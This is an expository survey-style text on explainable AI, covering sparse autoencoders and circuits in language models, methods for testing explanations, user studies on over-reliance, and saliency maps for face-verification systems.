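Both approaches need someone to choose the concepts in advance. Examining neurons one at a time is an unreliable way to find unexpected concepts because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) explains this with the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction instead of its own neuron.

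Suppose a layer with two neurons represents glasses as (1, 0), beards as (0, 1) and hats as (0.7, 0.7). The first neuron responds to glasses and hats, and the second to beards and hats. The activations (0.7, 0.7) could mean a hat, or weak signs of glasses and a beard together. This ambiguity does little harm if the features rarely occur together.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that separates such mixtures. It converts a layer's activations $h$ into a much longer list of feature values $z$, most of them zero, and rebuilds $h$ from that list. Training minimises

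$$\|h - Dz\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

where each column of $D$ is the direction of one feature. The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises large or numerous feature values. In the example, "hat" at 1 rebuilds (0.7, 0.7) exactly, and so do "glasses" and "beard" at 0.7 each. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.10 for the hat and 0.14 for the other two, so training favours the hat.

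The penalty also makes features look weaker than they are. The loss in the example is slightly lower with "hat" at 0.95 than at 1, although the hat is fully present. Newer versions avoid this by keeping only a fixed number of the largest values, or by giving each feature a threshold below which it counts as zero.

After training, people or language models name the features by examining the inputs that activate each one most. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this field, describes several ways the names can mislead. A feature for words that start with S may not activate on "short" because a separate feature for "short" activates instead. Up to half of the features in a badly tuned autoencoder almost never activate. Two autoencoders trained on the same data with different random seeds often share fewer than half of their features. As with LIME,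 a different seed can therefore produce a different explanation, although common features with clear meanings tend to be more stable.

### Circuits and interventions

A circuit is a group of features and the weights that connect them. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) gives the example of an image network in which a curve detector feeds neurons that respond to more complex shapes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) requires circuit explanations to identify particular internal variables and causal paths, predict the network's behaviour on new examples, and remain valid under interventions.

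Researchers intervene on features in three main ways. Ablation switches a feature off, steering strengthens it, and activation patching copies its value from a run on one input into a run on another. Barez and colleagues suggest checking whether the behaviour disappears without the feature, whether the feature alone can produce it, and whether the feature affects anything else. If two features do the same job, switching off one may change nothing, just as covering one eye changed nothing in the earlier occlusion example. Strong interventions can also create combinations of activations that never occur on real inputs, a problem they share with occlusion and RISE.

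Programs can now find some circuits automatically. *EXP-CAM* (2025) reports that Rajaram and colleagues extracted circuits for visual concepts and changed an image network's predictions by editing them.

### Results from large language models

Most of this research concerns language models. By 2024 researchers had extracted features from models with billions of parameters, but these sets of features are far from complete. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports that researchers at the AI company Anthropic considered their set orders of magnitude short of complete, and objects that nobody has defined a complete set.

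Researchers can measure what the features miss by using them in place of part of a model's computation. Cross-layer transcoders, a relative of sparse autoencoders, do this in each layer with sparse features whose connections people can trace. Barez and colleagues report that when such features fully replaced those parts of an 18-layer language model, its most likely next word matched the original model's for only about 50% of prompts. Researchers can make the two models match exactly on a single prompt by holding the attention weights fixed and adding back the errors, but then the match is not evidence that the features are right. The method also takes a lot of computing, about 3,844 hours on high-end chips for a model with nine billion parameters.

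Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether a sparse autoencoder's features help with a practical task, answering yes-or-no questions about texts from a language model's activations. They used 113 data sets, each with one question, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. They compared five standard methods and a sixth that used the autoencoder's features, and for each data set chose the one that did best on validation data. They chose the sixth method for 14 data sets, but including it as an option slightly lowered average performance on new test data. It also gave no average advantage with few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels. When the test texts differed from the training texts, it often did worse than logistic regression, one of the simplest methods.

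The feature names helped show why. One question was whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room". The eight features that best separated the two answers included one for mentions of living rooms, but also one for objects and materials in scientific experiments. Using only the most relevant feature raised the AUC on altered sentences by 0.024.

*Position* (2025) replies that sparse autoencoders are best used to discover unknown concepts. This is a reasonable defence, because logistic regression needs labelled examples of a concept that someone has already thought of. Barez and colleagues likewise recommend simpler methods when the concept is known in advance. But when Kantamneni and colleagues used autoencoders to look for faults in data sets, a task closer to discovery, simple methods could find the same faults. Barez and colleagues also describe a negative result from 2026, in which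 AI agents predicted a model's behaviour in altered situations no better with tools that read its activations than by reading transcripts of its behaviour. A developer may still get useful hypotheses from the features, but has to test each one separately.

### Features in face recognition networks

Face recognition networks learn facial attributes even when they are trained only to identify people. Diniz and Schwartz (2021), in *Face Attributes as Cues for Deep Face Recognition Understanding*, predicted these attributes from the hidden layers of such networks, with accuracy less than three percentage points below that of networks trained for the attributes. This shows that the hidden layers contain the information, but not that the networks use it to match faces.

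For *FaceMINT* (2025), Rot, Jutreša and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the embeddings from two face recognition networks, AdaFace and SwinFace. Most of the features had no clear meaning. Of the features they examined that responded to more than 10% of the photographs, the overwhelming majority showed no pattern. Many others responded to too few photographs to interpret, or to a single person. The researchers named 16 features between these extremes, then asked 89 people to describe what the photographs for 11 of those 16 had in common.

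| Name that the researchers gave | People who described the same thing |
|---|---|
| Caricatures, comics | 98.9% |
| Infants | 97.7% |
| Older men, beards | 97.7% |
| Young male Asians | 95.5% |
| Overweight | 59.6% |
| Squinting | 24.7% |
| Red cheeks | 19.1% |
| Large forehead | 16.9% |

People mostly agreed about age groups, beards and drawings, which many faces share, but much less about the forehead, the kind of individual facial part that human examiners use.

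Rot and colleagues also edited photographs to test five of the names. When they removed beards from 16 photographs, the average value of the "older men, beards" feature fell from 1.67 to 0. The number of active features hardly changed, so they conclude that the edits mostly switched off only the named feature. But some features may have switched off while others switched on. The similarity between the original and edited faces was also only 0.73, above the 0.25 threshold for a match but low enough to suggest the embedding changed in other ways too.

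Todorov, Rot and colleagues (2026), in *SCOUT*, changed the embeddings directly. A user types a description such as "bald person", and a vision-language model finds photographs that fit it and photographs that don't. The program then looks for features that are active much more often in the first set. It adds a chosen feature's direction $d$ to an embedding $x$ with strength α and scales the result back to length 1:

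$$x' = \frac{x + \alpha d}{\|x + \alpha d\|}$$

A separate network turns the new embedding into a picture, which shows whether the face looks balder. Todorov and colleagues then applied each feature at full strength, α = 1, to one photograph of each pair in a standard test. In the worst case, the false non-match rate rose from 0.23% to 0.73%. So for most pairs of photographs of the same person, no single feature decided the result.

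The test was lenient because its threshold allowed one false match in 100 comparisons, whereas NIST's demographic tables use a threshold that allows three in 100,000. Todorov and colleagues also did not report how often the edits created false matches, the error that matters most to a wrongly matched person. The toy embeddings show how an edit could create one. The probe (0.6, 0.8) scored 0.60 against the second stored photograph, (1, 0), below the threshold of 0.7. Adding the direction (1, 0) with α = 0.4 turns the probe into (0.78, 0.62), which scores 0.78 and matches.

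Descriptions of a face that use fewer features are also less complete. Todorov and colleagues used about 32 active features per face, and the embeddings rebuilt from them had a cosine similarity of only 0.77 to 0.83 with the originals. Rot and colleagues rebuilt the embeddings almost perfectly, but needed at least 200 active features per face, most of which nobody can name.

### What a name is worth to the person matched

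Suppose the police wrongly match a man with a blurred still from a shop camera, and an analyst tells him that the feature "older men, beards" was active for both photographs. This may be true, and he can confirm that he has a beard. But the same feature is probably active for thousands of other men in the gallery, so it doesn't explain why the system ranked him above them. The ranking may have depended on unnamed features, or on features like "large forehead", where most people would not recognise what the name refers to.

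He also can't check whether the feature raised his score. To check, someone with access to the network would have to weaken the feature in both embeddings and compare them again, and a vendor that keeps its model secret is unlikely to allow this.

A named feature may be more useful to a matched person as a reason to investigate the system. The feature "young male Asians" shows that AdaFace's embeddings contain information about ethnicity, sex and age together. This gives a young Asian man a specific reason to ask for the system's false match rate among people like him, though it doesn't prove that ethnicity caused any particular match.

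## How explanations are tested

An explanation is faithful if it identifies what caused the model's output, and plausible if it looks right to people. Suppose a bank's model refuses an applicant because of their postcode. An explanation based on the applicant's debts would be plausible but unfaithful, while one based on the postcode would be faithful, though the applicant may find it absurd.

People can't tell whether an explanation is faithful to the model just by looking at it. If a heatmap highlights an irrelevant part of a picture, the heatmap may be wrong, or the model may have relied on that part. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) reviewed 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. One in three offered no evidence except examples that looked reasonable.

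Plausibility also depends on how software draws the explanation. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, asked people whether heatmaps fitted the objects in photographs. The answers depended on whether the heatmaps used colours, contour lines or a plain mask. People also accepted maps that spilled over an object's edges more readily than maps that missed part of it.

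### Three levels of testing

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort tests by who takes part and how realistic the task is.

| Level | Who takes part | Example | What a good result shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functionally grounded | Nobody | Hide the features that the explanation ranks highest and measure the change in output | The explanation fits the model's behaviour under that change | Whether anyone understands it |
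| Human-grounded | Lay people on a simplified task | Predict the model's output with and without the explanation | People can use it for that task | Whether it helps professionals at work |
| Application-grounded | Intended users on the real task | Diagnose patients with and without the explanation | It improves decisions in that setting | Whether it is faithful |

Tests without people are cheap and make it easy to compare many methods. Some researchers cited by Nauta and colleagues also prefer them because simple explanations that match people's expectations do better in user studies, even when a less appealing explanation is closer to what the model did. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider such tests most suitable after user studies have shown that people can understand the kind of explanation being tested.

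Few papers include those user studies. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which 253 mentioned testing with people in the title or abstract and only 128, or 0.7%, had actually tested with people. This figure is almost certainly too low, because the search covered phrases such as "user interview" but not "user study". Nauta and colleagues, who reviewed only papers from leading conferences, found tests with users in one in five. The tests also vary in quality. Of the 128 papers, 13 didn't report how many people took part, and many mainly asked participants whether they found the method explainable.

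### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced two scores for heatmaps along with RISE. For the deletion score, a program hides the image step by step, starting with the pixels that the heatmap ranks highest, and runs the model after each step. If the heatmap is right, the model's score for the class should fall early. For the insertion score, the program starts with a blank or blurred image and reveals the highest-ranked pixels first, so the model's score should rise early. Both results are areas under a curve:

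$$\text{area} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{s_0 + s_n}{2} + \sum_{k=1}^{n-1} s_k\right)$$

Here $s_k$ is the model's score after $k$ of $n$ steps. A good heatmap has a small area for deletion and a large one for insertion.

Suppose a photograph of a dog has four equal regions, and two heatmaps rank them differently:

| Step | Heatmap A hides | Score for "dog" | Heatmap B hides | Score for "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
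| 0 | Nothing | 0.90 | Nothing | 0.90 |
| 1 | Head | 0.40 | Grass | 0.85 |
| 2 | Legs | 0.10 | Head | 0.35 |
| 3 | Grass | 0.05 | Legs | 0.05 |
| 4 | Sky | 0.00 | Sky | 0.00 |
| Area | | 0.25 | | 0.425 |

Heatmap A has the better deletion score because it puts the head first, and hiding the head lowers the model's score most.

The way the program fills hidden regions can distort this result. Suppose it fills them with grey, and the network responds to a grey strip below a dog as it would to a road, which it associates with cars. Hiding the grass might then lower the score from 0.90 to 0.40. If the next two scores are 0.15 and 0.05, heatmap B's area is 0.26, almost as good as A's. But the grey strip caused the fall, so the grass is no more important than before. With another filling, such as a blur, B might do badly again.

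Like the deletion test, occlusion and RISE fill in the parts of an image they hide, and the filling itself can change the model's output. If the test uses the same filling as the method, both can make the same errors, so the test may favour that method's heatmaps. Repeating the test with several fillings shows how far the ranking of methods depends on this choice. The sanity checks on heatmaps need no filling, but they don't test whether a map ranks the regions correctly.

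### Retraining after removal

Another solution is to train a new model on the altered images, so that they are familiar to it. Hooker and colleagues proposed one such test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The developer removes the highest-ranked features from every training and test case, trains a new model on what remains, and measures how much accuracy falls. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, point out that people often need explanations for models they can't access, let alone retrain.

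The new model may also rely on different features from the original. Suppose a model prices the earlier homes, which have 20 square metres per room, by floor area alone. An explanation that lists only floor area is completely faithful to this model. But if the developer removes floor area and retrains, the new model can use the number of rooms and be just as accurate, so the explanation would fail the test.

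If the heatmaps always outline the main object, removing the highlighted pixels from a picture of a dog leaves a dog-shaped hole, and the new network retrained on these altered images can also learn to recognise dogs by the hole. ROAR therefore measures how much information about the answer remains after removal, which is not quite the same as measuring what information the original model used.

### When methods disagree

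Developers often run several explanation methods on the same prediction. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, and 22 said they almost always did this, while 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods, and measured disagreement in several ways. Feature agreement is the share of top features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement counts only shared features in the same position. If one method ranks its top features as debt, income and missed payments, and another ranks them as debt, missed payments and age, their feature agreement is 2/3 and their rank agreement is 1/3.

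| Data | Methods compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal records with seven features | All 15 pairs | Rank correlation was negative for multiple people in 10 pairs |
| News sentences | All 15 pairs | Rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 in most cases |
| Photographs divided into patches | LIME and KernelSHAP | Rank correlation of 0.90 |
| Photographs, pixel by pixel | Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad | Rank correlation of 0.001 |

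Feature agreement was higher than most other measures on the criminal records, but this means little because each list contained five of only seven features. Two random lists would share 71% of their entries on average.

In a second study, 25 people from universities and companies compared pairs of explanations for the model trained on criminal records. When they saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 67% of the times it was an option, and the gradient multiplied by the input 7% of the times it was. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the theory behind a method or its publication date, and another third were that one explanation matched their intuition better. Choosing by intuition selects for plausibility rather than faithfulness. Krishna and colleagues also report that of the 14 people who said they had encountered disagreements at work, 12 (86%) described either a personal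 rule of thumb or no way to resolve them.

In many of these disagreements, both methods can be correct. In the earlier credit example, SHAP gave one applicant's debt a positive value and LIME gave it a negative one, and both were correct. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that we should not expect methods that compute different quantities to agree. It recommends first checking that both methods explain the same output with the same features, and then comparing how they treat absent features. The choice of baseline can also cause disagreement, according to *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024). However, a method that ranks the features differently each time it runs with the same settings is unstable.

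*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. Developers would then have to choose between conflicting explanations less often, but methods that agree can still be wrong.

### Heatmaps in experiments with people

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of heatmaps for image models, most of them with lay people. Of the 47 that included a comparison without heatmaps, 26 found a benefit, 14 found harm and 33 found no effect. These counts overlap because a study can find a benefit in one condition and none in another, and they don't show how large the effects were.

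Heatmaps helped most consistently when people had to find a bias or fault in the model. Participants who saw them were more likely to report that a model relied on something it shouldn't, and less willing to recommend a biased model for sale. But they didn't reject the biased models completely, and the captions experiment by Kim and colleagues shows that heatmaps can fail at this task too.

Müller found no convincing evidence that heatmaps help with simple image classification. Two studies reported benefits, but they compared heatmaps with random guessing or random pieces of the image, which are very weak baselines. Heatmaps rarely helped with difficult images either. In one study, people estimated the ages of faces equally well with normal and distorted heatmaps, so they probably made little use of what the maps showed.

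Some experiments test whether people understand a model by asking them to predict its output. None of those that Müller reviewed found that explanations consistently helped. In three experiments of this kind by Colin and colleagues, heatmaps helped people predict the output of a biased model and of one that correctly distinguished two similar kinds of leaves, but not of a model that often confused similar classes. Müller suggests that the maps in such cases looked almost the same whether the model was right or wrong. A heatmap can therefore help a developer find a general fault but may not help a user notice a single wrong answer.

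### Catching errors and over-reliance

Over-reliance means following a model's output when it is wrong. An explanation might reduce this by exposing the mistake, or increase it by making the output more convincing.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested written explanations with 320 people. Participants judged whether a person earned more than a certain income or whether a student passed a course. Everyone saw a language model's prediction, and three quarters also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations didn't significantly change participants' accuracy, but they made people follow the model more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong.

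In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of an AI's explanation separately from that of its answer. In their first experiment, 27 people solved visual pattern puzzles in three stages. They were right 37.0% of the time on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing a heatmap or written explanation. Their confidence hardly changed after they saw the answer, but they became more confident after seeing the explanation without becoming more accurate.

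A second experiment with 100 people also found that explanations for such puzzles didn't significantly improve on the answer alone. The third used logic questions from a law school admission test and had a very different result. Each of 80 people answered ten questions, six of which the AI got right.

| What people saw | Accuracy | Followed the AI when it was right | Answered correctly when the AI was wrong |
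|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Answer and a language model's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

The language model's explanations helped people accept right answers and correct wrong ones, although people still missed more than half of the AI's errors. Each group had only 20 people, but the difference is large. The result fits a suggestion by Fok and Weld, whom Müller cites, that explanations help only when people can use them to verify an answer. A reader can check a logical argument line by line, but can check little in a heatmap of a puzzle. The argument can be useful without being faithful, because it can be valid even if the model reached its answer another way.

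Experience also affects how people use explanations. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, explanations brought modest gains, but people working with the AI were mostly less accurate than the AI alone. Novices followed it more, which raised their overall accuracy but led them to accept more of its mistakes.

### Tests with professionals

Medicine has the most studies that test explanations with their intended users. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Among the studies that measured each outcome directly, clinicians understood the explanations well in 25 of 33, trust increased in 24 of 33, and decisions improved in 23 of 34. Only six studies tested whether explanations protected against the AI's errors. Explanations helped in two,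 made matters worse in two, and had mixed or no effects in the other two. The review rated about 60% of the studies at high risk of bias, often because they included so few clinicians.

The apparent benefits of explanations often shrink when a study separates their effect from that of the AI's answer. In one study, 35 neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad heatmap. The last increase was not statistically significant, and 31% of the decisions the surgeons changed because of the heatmap were wrong. In another study, more detailed explanations made 28 clinicians less accurate at diagnosing breast cancer.

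Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) found a more encouraging result in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They had 101 radiologists each diagnose 20 written cases with scans, randomly assigned to work alone or with one of three kinds of output from a language model. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis without detailed reasoning, with a margin of error from 0.3 to 14.2 points. A list of five possible diagnoses was less useful. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists followed it in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with 25% to 31% when the other two formats gave a wrong diagnosis.

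Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the model's step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists catch its errors. The evidence for this is weaker than the overall result suggests, because the model was right in 80% of cases when it gave its reasoning and in 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. The results still favoured the reasoning after a statistical adjustment for this difference. But the reasoning had no significant effect in cases where the model's correctness was the same in every format. There were fewer of these cases, and they were perhaps easier, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the explanation.

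Only four studies in the review by Ud Din and colleagues tested explanations in clinical practice or close to it. In one, 45 emergency physicians who received an AI's chest X-ray readings with Grad-CAM heatmaps during their normal work didn't change their diagnoses. Another, at three medical centres, found a significant improvement. Working conditions may partly explain such differences. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found over-reliance or related biases in three of 11 studies that examined whether clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or time was short.

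Clinicians' opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to its effects. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they had understood the explanations. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment found all three formats about equally helpful, although their accuracy differed between formats. So a questionnaire about whether users like or trust an explanation can't replace a task with right and wrong answers, and the task has to include cases where the model is wrong.

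## Heatmaps for face comparisons

Grad-CAM and most other heatmap methods explain a class score for one image. A face comparison produces a similarity score for two images, so a region of the probe matters only in relation to the other photograph. Developers can run Grad-CAM on the similarity score, but the maps are poor. Zhang and Günther (2026) give two reasons in *FAME*. First, Grad-CAM averages the gradients of each feature map over the whole grid, which suits networks that average their feature maps before the output, but face networks pass on every cell separately. Second, Grad-CAM assumes that each cell reflects the pixels beneath it, but in deep face networks, cells at the top of the grid responded to the centre of the face, so the heatmap can highlight the wrong area.

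### A pair that scores 0.62

Suppose two photographs have a similarity score of 0.62 and the threshold is 0.40. An analyst hides parts of the probe and compares the pair again:

| Hidden in the probe | Score | Drop | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.62 | | Yes |
| Eyes | 0.35 | 0.27 | No |
| Nose | 0.55 | 0.07 | Yes |
| Eyes and nose | 0.20 | 0.42 | No |

Hiding the eyes and the nose separately lowers the score by a total of 0.34, but hiding both together lowers it by 0.42. Hiding the nose lowers the score by 0.07 while the eyes are visible and by 0.15 once they are hidden, so the nose has no single share of the score. Shapley's rule would average each region's drops over the two orders of hiding, giving the eyes 0.31 and the nose 0.11. Those shares add up to 0.42, but they don't show that the nose matters about twice as much without the eyes. A heatmap has the same limitation because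 it gives each region one colour.

One region of a face can also substitute for another. In *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification*, Ozturk, Bhatta and colleagues (2025) trained networks on parts of faces and averaged their accuracy over seven test sets. A network given the whole photograph judged 95.09% of pairs correctly, compared with 94.41% for one given only the central quarter and 90.15% for one given only an upper corner. When so many parts of a face contain enough evidence by themselves, hiding any one of them may hardly change the score.

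### What a map for a pair should show

Williford, May and Byrne (2020), in *Explainable Face Recognition*, define the task with three photographs: the probe, a mate (another photograph of the same person) and a non-mate (a photograph of someone else). The map should mark the regions of the probe that make it more similar to the mate and less similar to the non-mate. They chose this definition because maps that compare only two photographs nearly always highlight the eyes and nose, whoever the people are.

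In *Explanation of Face Recognition via Saliency Maps*, Lu and Ebrahimi (2023) object that the regions most similar to the mate are not necessarily the least similar to the non-mate. The system also never compares three photographs at once. Lu and Ebrahimi still use three photographs, but ask for separate maps of what the probe shares with the mate and with the non-mate, along with an explanation of why the mate is the better match.

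*Towards Visual Saliency Explanations of Face Verification* (Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi, 2024) later reduced the task of explaining verification to a single pair of photographs. It requires a similarity map for each photograph if the system declares a match, and a dissimilarity map for each if it doesn't. An extended version, *Towards A Comprehensive Visual Saliency Explanation Framework for AI-based Face Recognition Systems* (Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi, 2024), adds identification, which it explains with a similarity map for each of the top K gallery photographs. K was five in the experiments.

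The definition for pairs fits how a system applies its threshold. But a person at the top of a candidate list may ask why the system ranked them above the next candidate, and the three-photograph definition is a more direct way to answer that question. With five separate similarity maps, the reader has to compare shades of red by eye.

### Hiding parts of a face

Anyone who can submit photographs and read the scores can explain a match by hiding parts of a face. Mery and Morris (2022), in *On Black-Box Explanation for Face Verification*, describe six ways to do this. The simplest moves a soft-edged round spot across the probe $B$ and records how far its score with the other photograph $A$ falls:

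$$H(i,j) = \text{score}(A, B) - \text{score}(A, B_{ij})$$

Here $B_{ij}$ is the probe with a spot at row $i$ and column $j$. Two photographs of the gymnast Simone Biles scored 0.5699 with ArcFace. Hiding one eye lowered the score to 0.4226, while hiding one ear lowered it only to 0.5643.

Greedy removal repeats the search and keeps the most important spot from each round hidden, so it can find regions that matter more once others are hidden, like the nose in the example above. Two other methods start from a black image and reveal spots. One shows each spot alone, and the other keeps earlier spots visible as it adds more. Another method alternates between revealing and hiding spots until it finds a small part of the face that scores nearly as high as the whole face. The last method averages the maps from the four removal and revealing methods.

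Mery and Morris preferred this average because its maps were stable and centred on the parts of the face that they considered relevant. This tests whether the maps are plausible, not whether they are faithful to the matcher. For an older matcher with hand-designed features, the maps often highlighted covered parts of the face, and Mery and Morris concluded that the matcher relied on the wrong regions. That may be true, but the maps could also have been wrong.

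Lu and Ebrahimi's S-RISE adapts RISE to pairs of photographs. It masks one photograph at a time with random soft spots, leaves the other unchanged, and weights each mask by the similarity score instead of a class score. It needs only the system's similarity scores. For a probe with a mate and a non-mate, it produces maps for both pairs and scales them according to the difference in similarity. Lu and Ebrahimi tested it on 50 such sets by removing the highest-ranked pixels until the system changed its decision. This took 20.8% of the pixels with 1,000 masks and 44.7% with ten. When they instead added pixels to a plain image, it took 13.8% and 35.8%. They did not test another method or a random ranking, so the results show that more masks help, but not how good the maps are.

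CorrRISE, from the 2024 papers, also needs only scores, but it returns a similarity map and a dissimilarity map for each photograph. For every pixel, it computes the correlation between the pixel's visibility in the masks and the resulting scores. If the correlation is positive, the score tends to be higher when the pixel is visible, so the pixel goes into the similarity map. Pixels with negative correlations go into the dissimilarity map. If the four rows of the table above were the masks, the correlation would be 0.94 for the eyes and 0.33 for the nose.

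The extended version uses 1,000 masks by default, each with ten black squares 30 pixels wide on a photograph 112 pixels wide. The program masks only one photograph at a time. Lu and colleagues explain that a system may otherwise match two strangers because both photographs have the same black squares.

### Working back from the embeddings

Developers with access to the network can use its internal signals. The two methods that Williford and colleagues introduce start from the triplet loss,

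$$L = \max\big(0,\; \|p - m\|^2 - \|p - n\|^2 + \alpha\big)$$

where $p$, $m$ and $n$ are the embeddings of the probe, mate and non-mate, and α is a margin. The loss is zero when the probe is closer to the mate than to the non-mate by at least the margin. Subtree EBP (short for excitation backpropagation) finds the neurons that affect this loss most, traces the positive signals behind each one back to the pixels, and averages the resulting maps. DISE hides pairs of small spots in the probe and gives more weight to spots that move it away from the mate and towards the non-mate. It places most of them around the eyes and nose, using a map from inside a network as a guide. Both methods return one map of the probe.

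Feature-guided gradient backpropagation (FGGB) works on a pair and returns maps of both similarity and dissimilarity. Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi (2024), in *Explainable Face Verification via Feature-Guided Gradient Backpropagation*, compute a separate gradient map for each of the $N$ numbers in a photograph's embedding. They drop the signs, scale every map to the same overall size, and combine them:

$$S = \sum_{k=1}^{N} \tilde{G}_k \left( \frac{a_k b_k}{\|a\|\,\|b\|} - \frac{t}{N} \right)$$

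Here $\tilde{G}_k$ is the scaled map for number $k$, $a$ and $b$ are the two embeddings, and $t$ is the threshold. Positive values of $S$ form the similarity map and negative values form the dissimilarity map. In the toy system with a threshold of 0.7, the probe (0.6, 0.8) and the stored photograph (1, 0) have a score of 0.6, which comes entirely from the first number. The weights of the two gradient maps are 0.6 − 0.35 = 0.25 and 0 − 0.35 = −0.35. They add up to −0.10, which is the score minus the threshold.

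The paper calls FGGB model-agnostic because it works on several networks, but it needs gradients, so a customer whose vendor keeps its model secret can't use it. A deeper problem is that two systems that always give the same scores could produce different heatmaps. Rotating the toy embeddings as before leaves every score unchanged, but changes the weights for the matching pair from 0.13 and 0.13 to 0.61 and −0.35. The gradient maps change too, but because FGGB drops their signs and rescales them, the two changes don't generally cancel out.

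FAME, by Zhang and Günther, adapts an attack on face recognition to explain comparisons. It calculates how each pixel should change to lower the similarity score, alters the photograph slightly in that direction, and repeats this 500 times. The pixels that changed most form the similarity map, after some blurring. Raising the score instead produces a dissimilarity map. FAME needs gradients and is slow because of its many steps. As with adversarial examples, the changes it finds may mean nothing to a person.

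Zhang and Günther doubt that a dissimilarity map always makes sense. Two strangers' faces may differ everywhere, so it is hard to say which region should be the most dissimilar. Zhang and Günther tested only their similarity maps numerically.

### The inpainting test

Nobody knows which regions decide an ordinary match, so Williford and colleagues built test cases in which the deciding region is known. They took 561 photographs of 95 people and used a generative program to repaint one of eight regions, such as the nose or eyebrows, to produce a slightly different face. The original and the repainted photograph differ only in that region, so a heatmap that explains why the system scores one as a closer match than the other should highlight it. The full set contains 3,648 triplets, each with a probe, a mate and a repainted non-mate.

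To score a map, a program replaces the highest-ranked pixels of the probe with pixels from a repainted version and checks whether the network now recognises the new identity. The table gives the share of triplets in which a 101-layer network did so. The 1% and 5% limits apply to the share of pixels outside the repainted region that the map wrongly marks.

| Method | All regions, 1% limit | All regions, 5% limit | Eyebrows, 1% limit |
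|---|---|---|---|
| DISE | 43.8% | 81.6% | 72.3% |
| Subtree EBP | 27.4% | 79.2% | 6.5% |
| Ordinary EBP | 14.3% | 62.6% | 1.0% |
| Contrastive EBP | 13.2% | 45.4% | 4.0% |

Subtree EBP did badly on eyebrows because the network doesn't represent them separately from the eyes, whereas DISE can hide the eyebrows without hiding the eyes. On a shallower network, subtree EBP did better than DISE overall, with 64.3% against 58.7% at the 5% limit.

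The main weakness of the test is its selection of cases. Williford and colleagues kept a triplet only if the network distinguished the original identity from the repainted one. For the 101-layer network, this left 543 triplets of 84 people, or 15% of the full set. The test therefore covers cases in which a single region was enough to change the identity. The network was right in all of them, so the test contains no false matches. Each network also has its own selection of triplets, so scores for different networks aren't comparable.

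Williford and colleagues also examined maps of unaltered photographs. They found no evidence that the networks used scars, moles or other local marks, which human examiners do use, and almost none that they used the shape of the head. If a man points out that the person in the probe has a scar and he doesn't, the network may not have taken the scar into account.

### Deletion tests on pairs

The deletion and insertion tests for classifiers measure the score for a class. Lu and colleagues adapt them to faces by measuring verification accuracy as a program gradually removes the highest-ranked pixels from a whole set of test photographs, or adds them to plain images. A good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score. The researchers test similarity maps on matching pairs and dissimilarity maps on non-matching pairs. The table gives their results for ArcFace on Labeled Faces in the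 Wild (LFW), a standard set of photographs.

| Method | Access needed | Similarity: deletion | Similarity: insertion | Dissimilarity: deletion | Dissimilarity: insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, adapted to pairs | Internals | 50.00 | 68.90 | | |
| RISE, adapted to pairs | Scores | 34.46 | 82.82 | | |
| MinPlus, a method by Mery related to the six above | Scores | 29.74 | 83.49 | | |
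| xFace, which hides regions systematically | Embeddings | 25.54 | 87.13 | 75.59 | 92.70 |
| FGGB | Gradients | 25.67 | 84.43 | 44.99 | 93.06 |
| CorrRISE | Scores | 23.37 | 87.15 | 79.64 | 90.23 |
| CorrRISE, corrected | Scores | 23.46 | 87.17 | 63.65 | 93.60 |

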